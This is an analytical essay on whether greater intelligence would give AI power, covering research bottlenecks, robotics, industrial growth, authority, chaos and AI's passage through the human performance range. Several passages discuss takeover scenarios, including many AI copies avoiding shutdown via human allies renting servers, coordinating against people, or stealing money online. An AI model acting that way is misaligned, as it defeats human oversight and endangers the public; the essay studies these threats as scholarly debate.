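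**Technology.** The slow step in developing a technology is usually finding out whether a design works. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects that however fast an AI could think, it would depend on imperfect humans to run its experiments for a very long time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a particular kind of AI would need to develop a particular technology, so very little evidence supports confident claims about this route to power in either direction.

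**Robots.** Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines. Factory robots have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have controlled machines from a distance since the late 1940s, to handle radioactive material and later to perform surgery. Amputees who farm and weld with two-fingered hooks show that even a simple gripper can do a lot under good control.

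Others think the hardware is a bigger problem. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. *And then we get the robots*, in Inference Magazine, adds that robot hands are often weak, so even perfect software couldn't make today's robots do everything people do. Both sides could be right about different jobs. A manufacturer can redesign a production line around simple grippers, but a plumber has to work with whatever pipes are in the house. In either case, the slowest step at first would be building enough robots, because so few exist.

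### Speed, copies and coordination

Machines would also have advantages that don't depend on the quality of their ideas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. Models at the time could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. The same speed makes waiting a bigger handicap. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do more than three months' worth of thinking while it waited a day for someone to answer an email.

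In a Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that such speed allows an AI to complete training that would take a human more than a lifetime. It could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that people discovered five years ago. It could also be an expert in many sciences at once and notice when a method from one would solve a problem in another.

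Holden Karnofsky puts even more weight on copying. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. Training an AI takes much more compute than running it. He calculates that if human-level AI arrived around 2036, whoever trained it could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and far more than the "at least millions" that Chan and colleagues estimate for a single developer. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or do research to make themselves cheaper to run.

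Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs could probably avoid being switched off by finding somewhere safe to run, for instance by getting human allies to rent servers for them. He thinks it is reasonable to answer many frightening stories by arguing that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so none could overpower the rest. In his view, this answer fails if the AIs side with one another against people.

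His case therefore depends heavily on coordination, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Identical copies should coordinate more easily than millions of people who have never met, because the copies can have the same goals and share what they learn. Their similarity is also a weakness, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. If half the copies worked loyally for people, hundreds of millions of AIs could be guarding against hundreds of millions of others.

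### Power over all opposition

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim, that a superintelligence would defeat everyone who opposed it. Their book's chapter on such a conflict is titled "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website). They think a superintelligence might not even need robots, since a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

A plan like that requires the AI to get most of its science right with very few experiments. Yudkowsky has long thought that a great intelligence could learn an extraordinary amount from very little data. In 2008 he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, a passage that a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quotes as an example of exaggeration. He claimed only that it would be considering the theory,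 not that it would know the theory was true. Amodei points out that particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories but lack the data to choose between them. A superintelligence might likewise invent a thousand promising designs for a weapon and still have to test them to find the one that works. The strong claim is much more plausible for technologies that an AI can simulate accurately, or test quickly and secretly, than for those that need years of visible experiments.

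Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the website of If Anyone Builds It that more intelligence may not always translate directly into more power, because the world is complicated and abilities can run into bottlenecks. They think their conclusion still holds because, as they also argue about intelligence itself, an AI with limitations could still be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees.

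This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that more intelligence would bring no more power. It gives less support to the idea that the power would come soon, because a superintelligence that spent thirty years working through its bottlenecks would fit the comparison just as well.

### How much does more intelligence help?

Amodei tries to answer the question of time by borrowing an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots is little use once it has run out of planes. The *marginal return* to pilots is what one more pilot adds. Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a task, and how soon? He lists five things that could limit the answer:

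- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physics is his example.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow so fast that even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can hold up technologies that work well, as happened with nuclear power.
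- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Some of these limits would weaken with time. An AI might learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects AI to run into limits everywhere at first and then gradually find ways around most of them.

Amodei applies this to biology, where he used to work. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei thinks such delays suggest that good ideas were scarce. The same researchers also tend to make several of these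 discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years.

Clinical trials would take time too, but many are slow because the drug barely works and researchers need a huge number of patients to detect the benefit. The COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months.

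Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a hundred years of progress in one year, although he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. The difference is that some delays are fixed. Millions of AIs could run many projects at once without making any single experiment much shorter, just as a baker with a hundred ovens can bake a hundred times as many loaves in a morning but must still wait forty minutes for the first.

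In the comments on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum post of the essay, one reader objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for those 5 to 10 years. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other limits will remain. That is a fair answer for limits like the time cells take to grow, but it is less convincing for limits that intelligence can get around, since a much smarter AI should presumably get around them sooner.

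Amodei takes a moderate view of scientific progress, but he is closer to Yudkowsky on power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and writes that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He doesn't think AI's lack of a body would prevent this, because AI could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and people already do much work for others they have never met.

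These two views are compatible, because slow experiments hold back everybody and beating an opponent only requires being ahead. An army from 1945 would probably have crushed any army from 1935, although ten years is a small part of the history of technology. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, an AI or its owner could gain a similar lead in about a year, as long as the rival had no similar AI and the new weapons didn't take too long to build.

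### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the idea of compressed progress from biology to technology as a whole. They estimate that developers can run about ten times as many AIs on the same hardware each year, and that the hardware for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives

*10 × 2.5 = 25*

so the amount of research that AI could do grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4%. While AI does only a tiny part of the world's research, the difference hardly matters. Once AI does as much as people do, total research effort should start to grow extremely fast.

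To get a century of progress in a decade, they calculate, the world would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it. Ten times as much would be nowhere near enough, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Over ten years that is

*5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million*

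which would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress. This ignores experiments and equipment, so they raise the requirement to 10,000 times as much effort, and the cautious scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

They give several reasons why experiments might not slow progress too much. With so much thought available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data or run simulations. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged.

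The argument is weakest in its allowance for experiments. If laboratories and thought are strong complements, as planes and pilots are, a thousand times more thought than necessary could still achieve very little. Average progress across fields is also a poor measure of power. A century of progress in pure mathematics with hardly any in manufacturing might count as rapid progress overall, but it wouldn't help anyone win a war, except perhaps by breaking codes.

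### Robots that build robots

Manufacturing could also speed up if robots could do factory work. Today it makes little sense to build ten times as many factories, because there would not be enough people to work in them. With robots doing the work, factories could make the robots needed to staff new factories. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of work around the clock.

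Binder calculates how fast such an economy could grow from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables record, for instance, how much steel and electricity it takes to make machinery. From these he works out the fastest rate at which all the industries together could produce more of themselves. If that rate is *g* per year, output doubles every

*ln 2 / g*

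years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The full calculation, in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts with free labour and adds one complication after another. For factories that run day and night with normal maintenance, the results are:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate *g* | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 11 months |
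| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also some output for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

The American economy takes decades to double, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology apart from the automation itself. In a later part of the series, the estimated doubling time is four to eight months, assuming production methods better suited to robots. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, though these would require far more advanced technology.

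In their review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek also find that self-reproducing machines would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's view, since the power would come from huge numbers of fairly ordinary machines and wouldn't require superintelligence.

All these doubling times apply to an economy already reorganised around growth. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Machine tools would run short, and electricity generation would need about four years to double. A commenter on the first part of the series suspected that advanced chip production would be the slowest to expand, but still expected rapid growth. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder sensibly pointed out that the calculations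 show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence that the singularity had begun.

If rapid industrial growth does begin, whoever starts first could gain great power. Binder points out that military strength still depends on industry, and a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. But nobody would get that lead in the first two years, when there would still be too few robots and power stations. These are also hard to build in secret, so rivals would have time to start building their own.

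## The case that power depends on more than intelligence

A head start in building robots would make somebody very powerful, but not necessarily the most intelligent system involved. A company would own the robots and answer to a government, and people of fairly ordinary ability might run both the company and the government. Critics of the argument that intelligence brings power think this arrangement is normal and would remain so even if some of the minds involved were superintelligent.

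### Authority and trust

In May 2026, Patel described a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks all three are obviously very competent, but that people who imagine a superintelligence don't picture a more capable version of Trump.

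If superintelligence is defined to include power, the term is useless for forecasting, because nobody could call an AI superintelligent until it had started getting its way in the world. Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract concepts. Tests can measure that skill, and AI is plainly getting better at it, but forecasters would then have to show that it leads to power. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height. People can easily confuse the two meanings, using mathematics scores to show that AI is becoming more intelligent and then the broader meaning to conclude that it will be powerful.

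A definition of intelligence based on solving problems and learning avoids most of this trouble. It includes the skills needed to win an election or command an army, but not the votes or soldiers themselves.

Patel argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. This differs from games like Go or the negotiation game Diplomacy, where the players start out roughly equal and the better strategist tends to win. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. When a new president takes office at noon on inauguration day, one person loses command of the armed forces and another gains it, although neither person's intelligence has changed.

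Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that developers are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at coding doesn't bring much power.

One of his readers asked whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If the extra points would help Trump and someone with an IQ of 70 couldn't become president, then intelligence still matters a great deal, and the most powerful people don't have the highest IQs only because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter too. AI training is also unlikely to stop at coding, since companies would pay a lot for AI that can negotiate, sell and manage.

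This addresses skill but not authority. An AI with all of Trump's political gifts still couldn't stand for election, but it might not need to, because people can lend it their authority. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that superintelligence would transform the economy quickly, but he warns in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* that people will delegate too much to machines. A minister who signs whatever an AI drafts keeps the formal authority and can, in principle, stop signing, but stopping becomes harder once nobody in the ministry remembers how to do the work.

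There are early signs that governments rely on AI, but not yet that they delegate decisions to it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Presumably much of that use was drafting and summarising, which gives an AI some influence over a decision but no authority to make it.

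Trust would also matter less to a ruler who didn't need human help. A dictator can do without the trust of most of the population, but he needs soldiers and police who obey him, and dictators have fallen when those forces refused. Reliable military robots would remove that check. Patel's objection is therefore very strong when people do nearly all the work of governing and fighting, but it would weaken as machines took over those jobs.

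### Clever people and clever countries

Patel also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. His intelligence gave him little power, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Perhaps intelligence brings power mainly to groups.

The economist Garett Jones has tried to put numbers on this. According to Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, a person who scores 15 IQ points higher than someone else in the same country earns about 15% more, perhaps less. In rural Pakistan the figure was 13%. Between countries, a difference of 15 points in the average score goes with 150% higher productivity. In an interview, Instituto Strom's *Hive Mind* (2018), the figures are about 1% higher wages per point for a person and 6% higher GDP per point for a nation. Compounded over 15 points, these come to nearly the same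 thing:

*1.01¹⁵ ≈ 1.16 and 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 2.40*

so wages are 16% higher and GDP is 140% higher.

Jones gives four possible reasons for the gap. People who score higher tend to be more patient, so a country full of them saves and invests more. They cooperate more in repeated experimental games. They seem more likely to vote for policies that favour markets and trade, which Jones thinks make countries richer. And with some products, a single mistake ruins the whole thing. If such a product takes twenty steps and workers get each one right 95% of the time, about 36% of the products work. At 99%, about 82% do. This small difference in skill more than doubles the number of working products, but no single worker could achieve that alone.

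The best evidence on individuals comes from Sweden, whose army used to test nearly all young men at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million of these men to their later careers. About 26,000 had become chief executives. Those who headed large companies had a median income in the top 0.1%, but their median cognitive ability was in the top 17%, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and fewer than a fifth of them were in the top 5% for ability.

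The army's psychologists also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, which in turn was a better predictor than height. (Patel's remark about height doesn't hold for Swedish executives, though it may be true of presidents.) Together, the three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. For each head of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of traits but never got such a job.

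PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* reports a similar pattern in another Swedish study, of 59,387 men. Cognitive ability rose with earnings in general, but not among the very highest earners.

These results show that intelligence is a poor guide to who reaches the top, but it could still help someone who wanted to get there. Science Norway reports that Samuli Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of the cleverest people don't want to be chief executives because of the pressure and uncertainty. An AI might not share that reluctance.

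The national figures are much less reliable. Jones relies on averages that the psychologist Richard Lynn and two co-authors compiled from published studies. Jones says some of these studies used large, carefully chosen samples, while others used whatever ordinary classrooms were available. He thinks the averages are still usable because they agree fairly well with international tests in mathematics and science, but he hopes someone will replace them with better ones. The tests can also be poorly suited to a country. Researchers in Bangladesh changed "apple" to "mango" and "piano" to "flute", and still weren't willing to report their results as IQ scores.

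Even accurate national averages wouldn't show that intelligence makes countries rich, because poverty also lowers test scores. Jones cites a 13-point gap between children in two similar Indian villages, one of which had too much fluoride in its water, and evidence that lead lowers children's scores in the Philippines. Scores in developed countries have risen by two or three points a decade, which is too fast for genes to be the reason. Some of the gap between 15% and 150% may also reflect how people are paid. Econlib points out that IQ predicts job performance better than it predicts income. If pay differs less between good and bad workers than the quality of their work does, wages understate how much intelligence improves an individual's work.

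The 150% figure is a correlation in poor data, and the true effect could be far smaller. But the basic idea doesn't depend on that figure, since nobody could build a space shuttle alone.

But AI would hardly be alone, since a developer that runs millions of copies of one model already has a group. The copies might do well on Jones's list. They could be extremely patient, and if they make fewer mistakes than people, they would be excellent at fragile work. Patel largely agrees. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. That would ease fears of a single brilliant AI, but not the fear that machines will end up running the economy.

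The other difficulty with all this evidence is its narrow range. The Swedish data compare men only with each other, so they leave out differences in intelligence as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who is best, but only because nearly all of them are already tall. A weak correlation among people is likewise compatible with a huge advantage for something far outside the human range. But the benefits of intelligence could just as well flatten out, and human data can't show which would happen.

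### A world that waits

Even if AI systems are both intelligent and numerous, other constraints may slow them down. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published in October 2025, Fukuyama argues that economic growth is held back by the difficulty of turning ideas into objects, not by a shortage of intelligence, which humanity has more of than ever before. A smart machine might design a better mousetrap, but someone has to make it, find out why it doesn't work, and change the design, usually many times.

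Fukuyama's best example is drinking water. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for one, water workers don't want to lose their jobs, shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and sell it at extortionate prices. An AI might understand all of this perfectly and still have no way to get the pipes laid. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) similarly criticizes forecasters who write as if advanced AI would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

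The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most detailed version of this view in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a new AI method has to go through several stages before it changes much. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to decide to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. They expect this to take decades even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast.

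Electricity is the main historical example for this view. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators had done little for productivity. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more freedom.

Safety concerns slow progress further. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades because it was unsafe to put them on the roads in large numbers while they still drove badly. Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious. The software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but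 missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had partly been predicting sepsis from its treatment, because one of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

A made-up drug shows how much such delays matter. Suppose it takes ten years to develop. Two of those years go on thinking, which includes choosing a target, designing the molecule and analysing results. The other eight go on growing cells, testing animals, treating patients and waiting for approval. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, two years shrink to about a week, and the drug arrives after

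*8 + 2/100 = 8.02 years*

This is the same bottleneck formula that limits AI research. An infinitely intelligent AI that sped up only the thinking would save one more week.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that better thinking would not shorten the other eight years. Suppose six of them are human trials. As Amodei points out, very effective drugs can get through trials faster, so a better drug might cut the six years to two and the total to about four. An AI could also develop a thousand drugs at once, if it could find enough laboratories and patients.

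AI Futures Project gives a similar answer about cars. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars took decades largely because AI learned much less from each hour than a person does, which may not always be true. This is a good point about learning, but a teenager also starts with sixteen years' experience of the world. Even after a car has learned to drive safely, its maker has to prove that to a regulator. Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes an enormous number of miles to show that a car causes fewer of them.

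The group also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals take years to buy a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to arrange it. After an update in 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The company briefly withdrew it, and millions of people then resumed asking it factual questions. Fear of small errors seems unlikely to hold everyone back for decades.

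An AI seeking power could also choose methods that involve little waiting. Safety rules such as clinical trials and licences mostly slow down people who obey them, so they would do little to slow an AI stealing money online or someone making a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is reasonable in an essay about the economy but leaves a large gap in an argument about power.

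The obstacle in Fukuyama's water system example is harder to get around, because it is other people's interests. A very able politician might still manage it by compensating the workers, finding a cheaper route for the pipes, or making the finance minister want the credit. Cities have built water systems despite similar quarrels. AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to be good at this kind of politics, including persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That may be right, but some residents would still lose under the plan, and understanding exactly why they object would not end their opposition.

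Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that many persuasion experiments test only small requests, such as to agree with a statement or give a £20 bonus to charity. A guard asked to release a dangerous prisoner would have far more to lose.

They also think people can decide how much power to give AI, however capable it becomes. People got their own power mostly from technology, and they can use AI to add to it. An organisation can give an AI only the access it needs for a job, check its work, and install an automatic cutoff for when something goes wrong. This would work well with an AI no more capable than people using their own AI tools. If an AI became much more capable than its supervisors and their tools combined, they might not notice how it was using its access.

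### What no amount of thinking can settle

Particle physicists can't choose between their theories without more data, and a superintelligence would have the same problem.

Fukuyama goes further, claiming that no superintelligence will ever be able to simulate how material objects behave under real conditions. This is too strong, since engineers already simulate aircraft and bridges well enough to reject most bad designs before building them. His claim is more convincing when applied to societies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that learning more about economic policy may require experiments on whole populations, which people rightly seldom allow. AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how good at learning an AI would have to become before it could extract something useful from them. An AI could surely learn a lot from these conversations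 about what people worry about, but it can't learn from them what effects a tax would have if no country has tried it.

Chaos puts a stricter limit on prediction, because tiny errors grow so fast. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. Twelve bounces multiply it by

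*5¹² ≈ 244 million*

which turns the width of an atom into a couple of centimetres, about the size of a bumper. After that, nobody can say which way the ball will go. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Someone who knew the ball's position to a hundredth of a millimetre could predict about five bounces. Knowing it 100,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add only about seven more.

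Intelligence can't remove this limit because quantum physics doesn't allow perfect measurement, as AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains. Where such limits are tight, people may already perform nearly as well as possible, leaving a superintelligence little advantage over them. AI Impacts credits an argument of this kind to the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. As the title of their *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* suggests, they don't expect AI to win by out-planning everyone over the long term.

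Politics might be one of the areas where people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. This can now be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above them.

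Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who mostly worked alone, although teams do better. The AI systems might also have copied the current market price, which was supplied with each question and is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. One older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

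Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the prices they had been shown. 442 were clearly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The best machines, the best people and the crowd may have performed about equally well because they had all seen the same prices, and because the crowd was already at least 95% sure of the answer to half of the questions, which left very little to improve. Their similar results therefore don't necessarily show a limit on how accurate predictions can be. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has matched people but not beaten them. For it to keep holding, AI would have to stop improving at almost exactly its current level.

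AI Futures Project, like Yudkowsky, doesn't believe that evolution put humans at the limit of forecasting ability. In 1980, someone looking for that limit would probably have chosen professional pundits. Superforecasters later beat the previous best, and better ways of combining many people's forecasts then beat individuals. The group agrees that some error is unavoidable and that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

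People can also deal with unpredictability by arranging things so that it doesn't matter. Roofs and central heating, for example, protect them from weather that nobody can forecast a month ahead. Similarly, a good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, lets it settle, and aims again, so she doesn't have to calculate twelve bounces ahead. One reader of Heninger's essay argued that the more control you have over outcomes, the less you need long-range forecasts. Another, commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, wrote that a capable AI would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

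*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* concludes that chaos would limit what a superintelligence could do but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting people. This seems right, since chaos makes prediction equally hard for the superintelligence's opponents. But an AI can use control in place of prediction only if it already has some control, so the argument works better for an AI that runs factories and computer networks than for one that is still trying to get hold of them.

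### Delay or denial?

The slowness of the world is a reason to expect delay. In the drug example, the drug still arrives, and even Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects over several decades. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably more right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The need for experiments also mostly causes delay, except where nobody can or will ever run the experiment.

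The objection from authority does deny that intelligence is enough for power. An AI could be superintelligent for a century and have no power, if people gave it none and it couldn't take any. But if people chose to give it power, the need for authority wouldn't slow things down, because a government can hand over a decision in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can keep AI under control is a denial of the same kind, and it is independent of their forecast of slow adoption.

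The evidence about groups counts only against the idea that one brilliant mind would dominate everyone else, so it gives no reason to think that millions of AIs working together would be weak. Chaos permanently rules out some abilities, such as predicting the thirteenth bounce of a pinball, but an AI could be extremely powerful without them.

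## How fast machines have passed through the human range

How soon extremely powerful AI could arrive depends partly on how long machines take to get from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. They have already made this passage in several fields, and AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists attempts to time it, mostly for games. The group's main results are:

| Field | Start | End | Time taken |
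|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Better than any human (2017) | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a photo-sorting test | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Most of these took decades, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow human range. On ImageNet, AI took three years to go from the level of a person who hadn't studied the categories to that of a person who had. The test includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so studying beforehand leads to far fewer mistakes, but the gap between those two people is still much smaller than the gap between the worst performer and the best. The StarCraft figure also stops short of the best players.

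Even for a single game, the endpoints involve some guesswork. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, ends the passage in 2017, when the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Winning a three-game match doesn't prove that a program is the better player, so she also used a later result. That October, a newer version won 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten Ke. Suppose the older version had only an 11% chance of winning any one game against him, so that its odds were 11 to 89. If odds multiply, as they do in the Elo rating system, the newer version's odds against him were

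*(89/11) × (11/89) = 1*

or even. If the older version was any better than that, the newer one was stronger than the best human. The start of the passage is less certain. Early Go programs mostly didn't play in human tournaments and so had no ratings, and Grace had to rely on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website. That is why she gives only a minimum of thirty years.

Estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range depend on where the range is taken to start and end. An older page by AI Impacts gives about 25 years for Go, counting the time AI took to cover most of the range. It gives about forty years for chess, but it starts with programs already rated 1300, while a beginner is rated about 800 and a world champion about 2800. The programs gained 1,500 points in those forty years, or 37.5 a year, so at that pace the missing 500 points would have added another thirteen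 years. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best one, but AI Impacts guessed that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

Each of these programs could do only its own task. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace considers whether more general AI might pass through the human range faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled. For comparison, she very roughly estimated the effect of doubling the size of a human brain. Brain size varies by about 10% around the average, so a doubled brain would be about seven standard deviations above it. If brain size and intelligence have a correlation of one third, that implies about two standard deviations more intelligence, which might add 300 rating points. At that rate, AI would cross the 2,000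 points from beginner to champion in about seven doublings, instead of 33 or more. This is a big extrapolation, because no human brain is anywhere near seven standard deviations above the average, but it shows why slow progress through the human range in chess needn't mean slow progress everywhere.

### Mathematics in under four years

General language models have since crossed most of the human range in mathematics much faster than any program crossed it in chess.

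| Date | What AI did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Solved many school problems but could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| July 2025 | Reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students |
| May 2026 | Resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry |
| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
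| October 2026 | Produced 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician guiding the search |

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems from Epoch AI, have risen in the same way. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch revised the tier in between, so the questions weren't exactly the same, but the revision can't explain a change that large.

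The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

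Alpöge's part in the proof makes it harder to say where AI now stands. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still checking. If it holds up, at least one person could reach the same result unaided. But nobody could have produced October's 706 results in a month, so AI now exceeds any individual in the quantity of good mathematics it produces.

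Machines went from unreliable addition to the Riemann hypothesis in less than four years, and from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months. A person who wins olympiad gold at seventeen usually needs a decade or more to become a leading mathematician, if they ever do. But sixteen months is still much longer than the one day that Alexander inferred from Yudkowsky's drawing.

### Software, measured in human time

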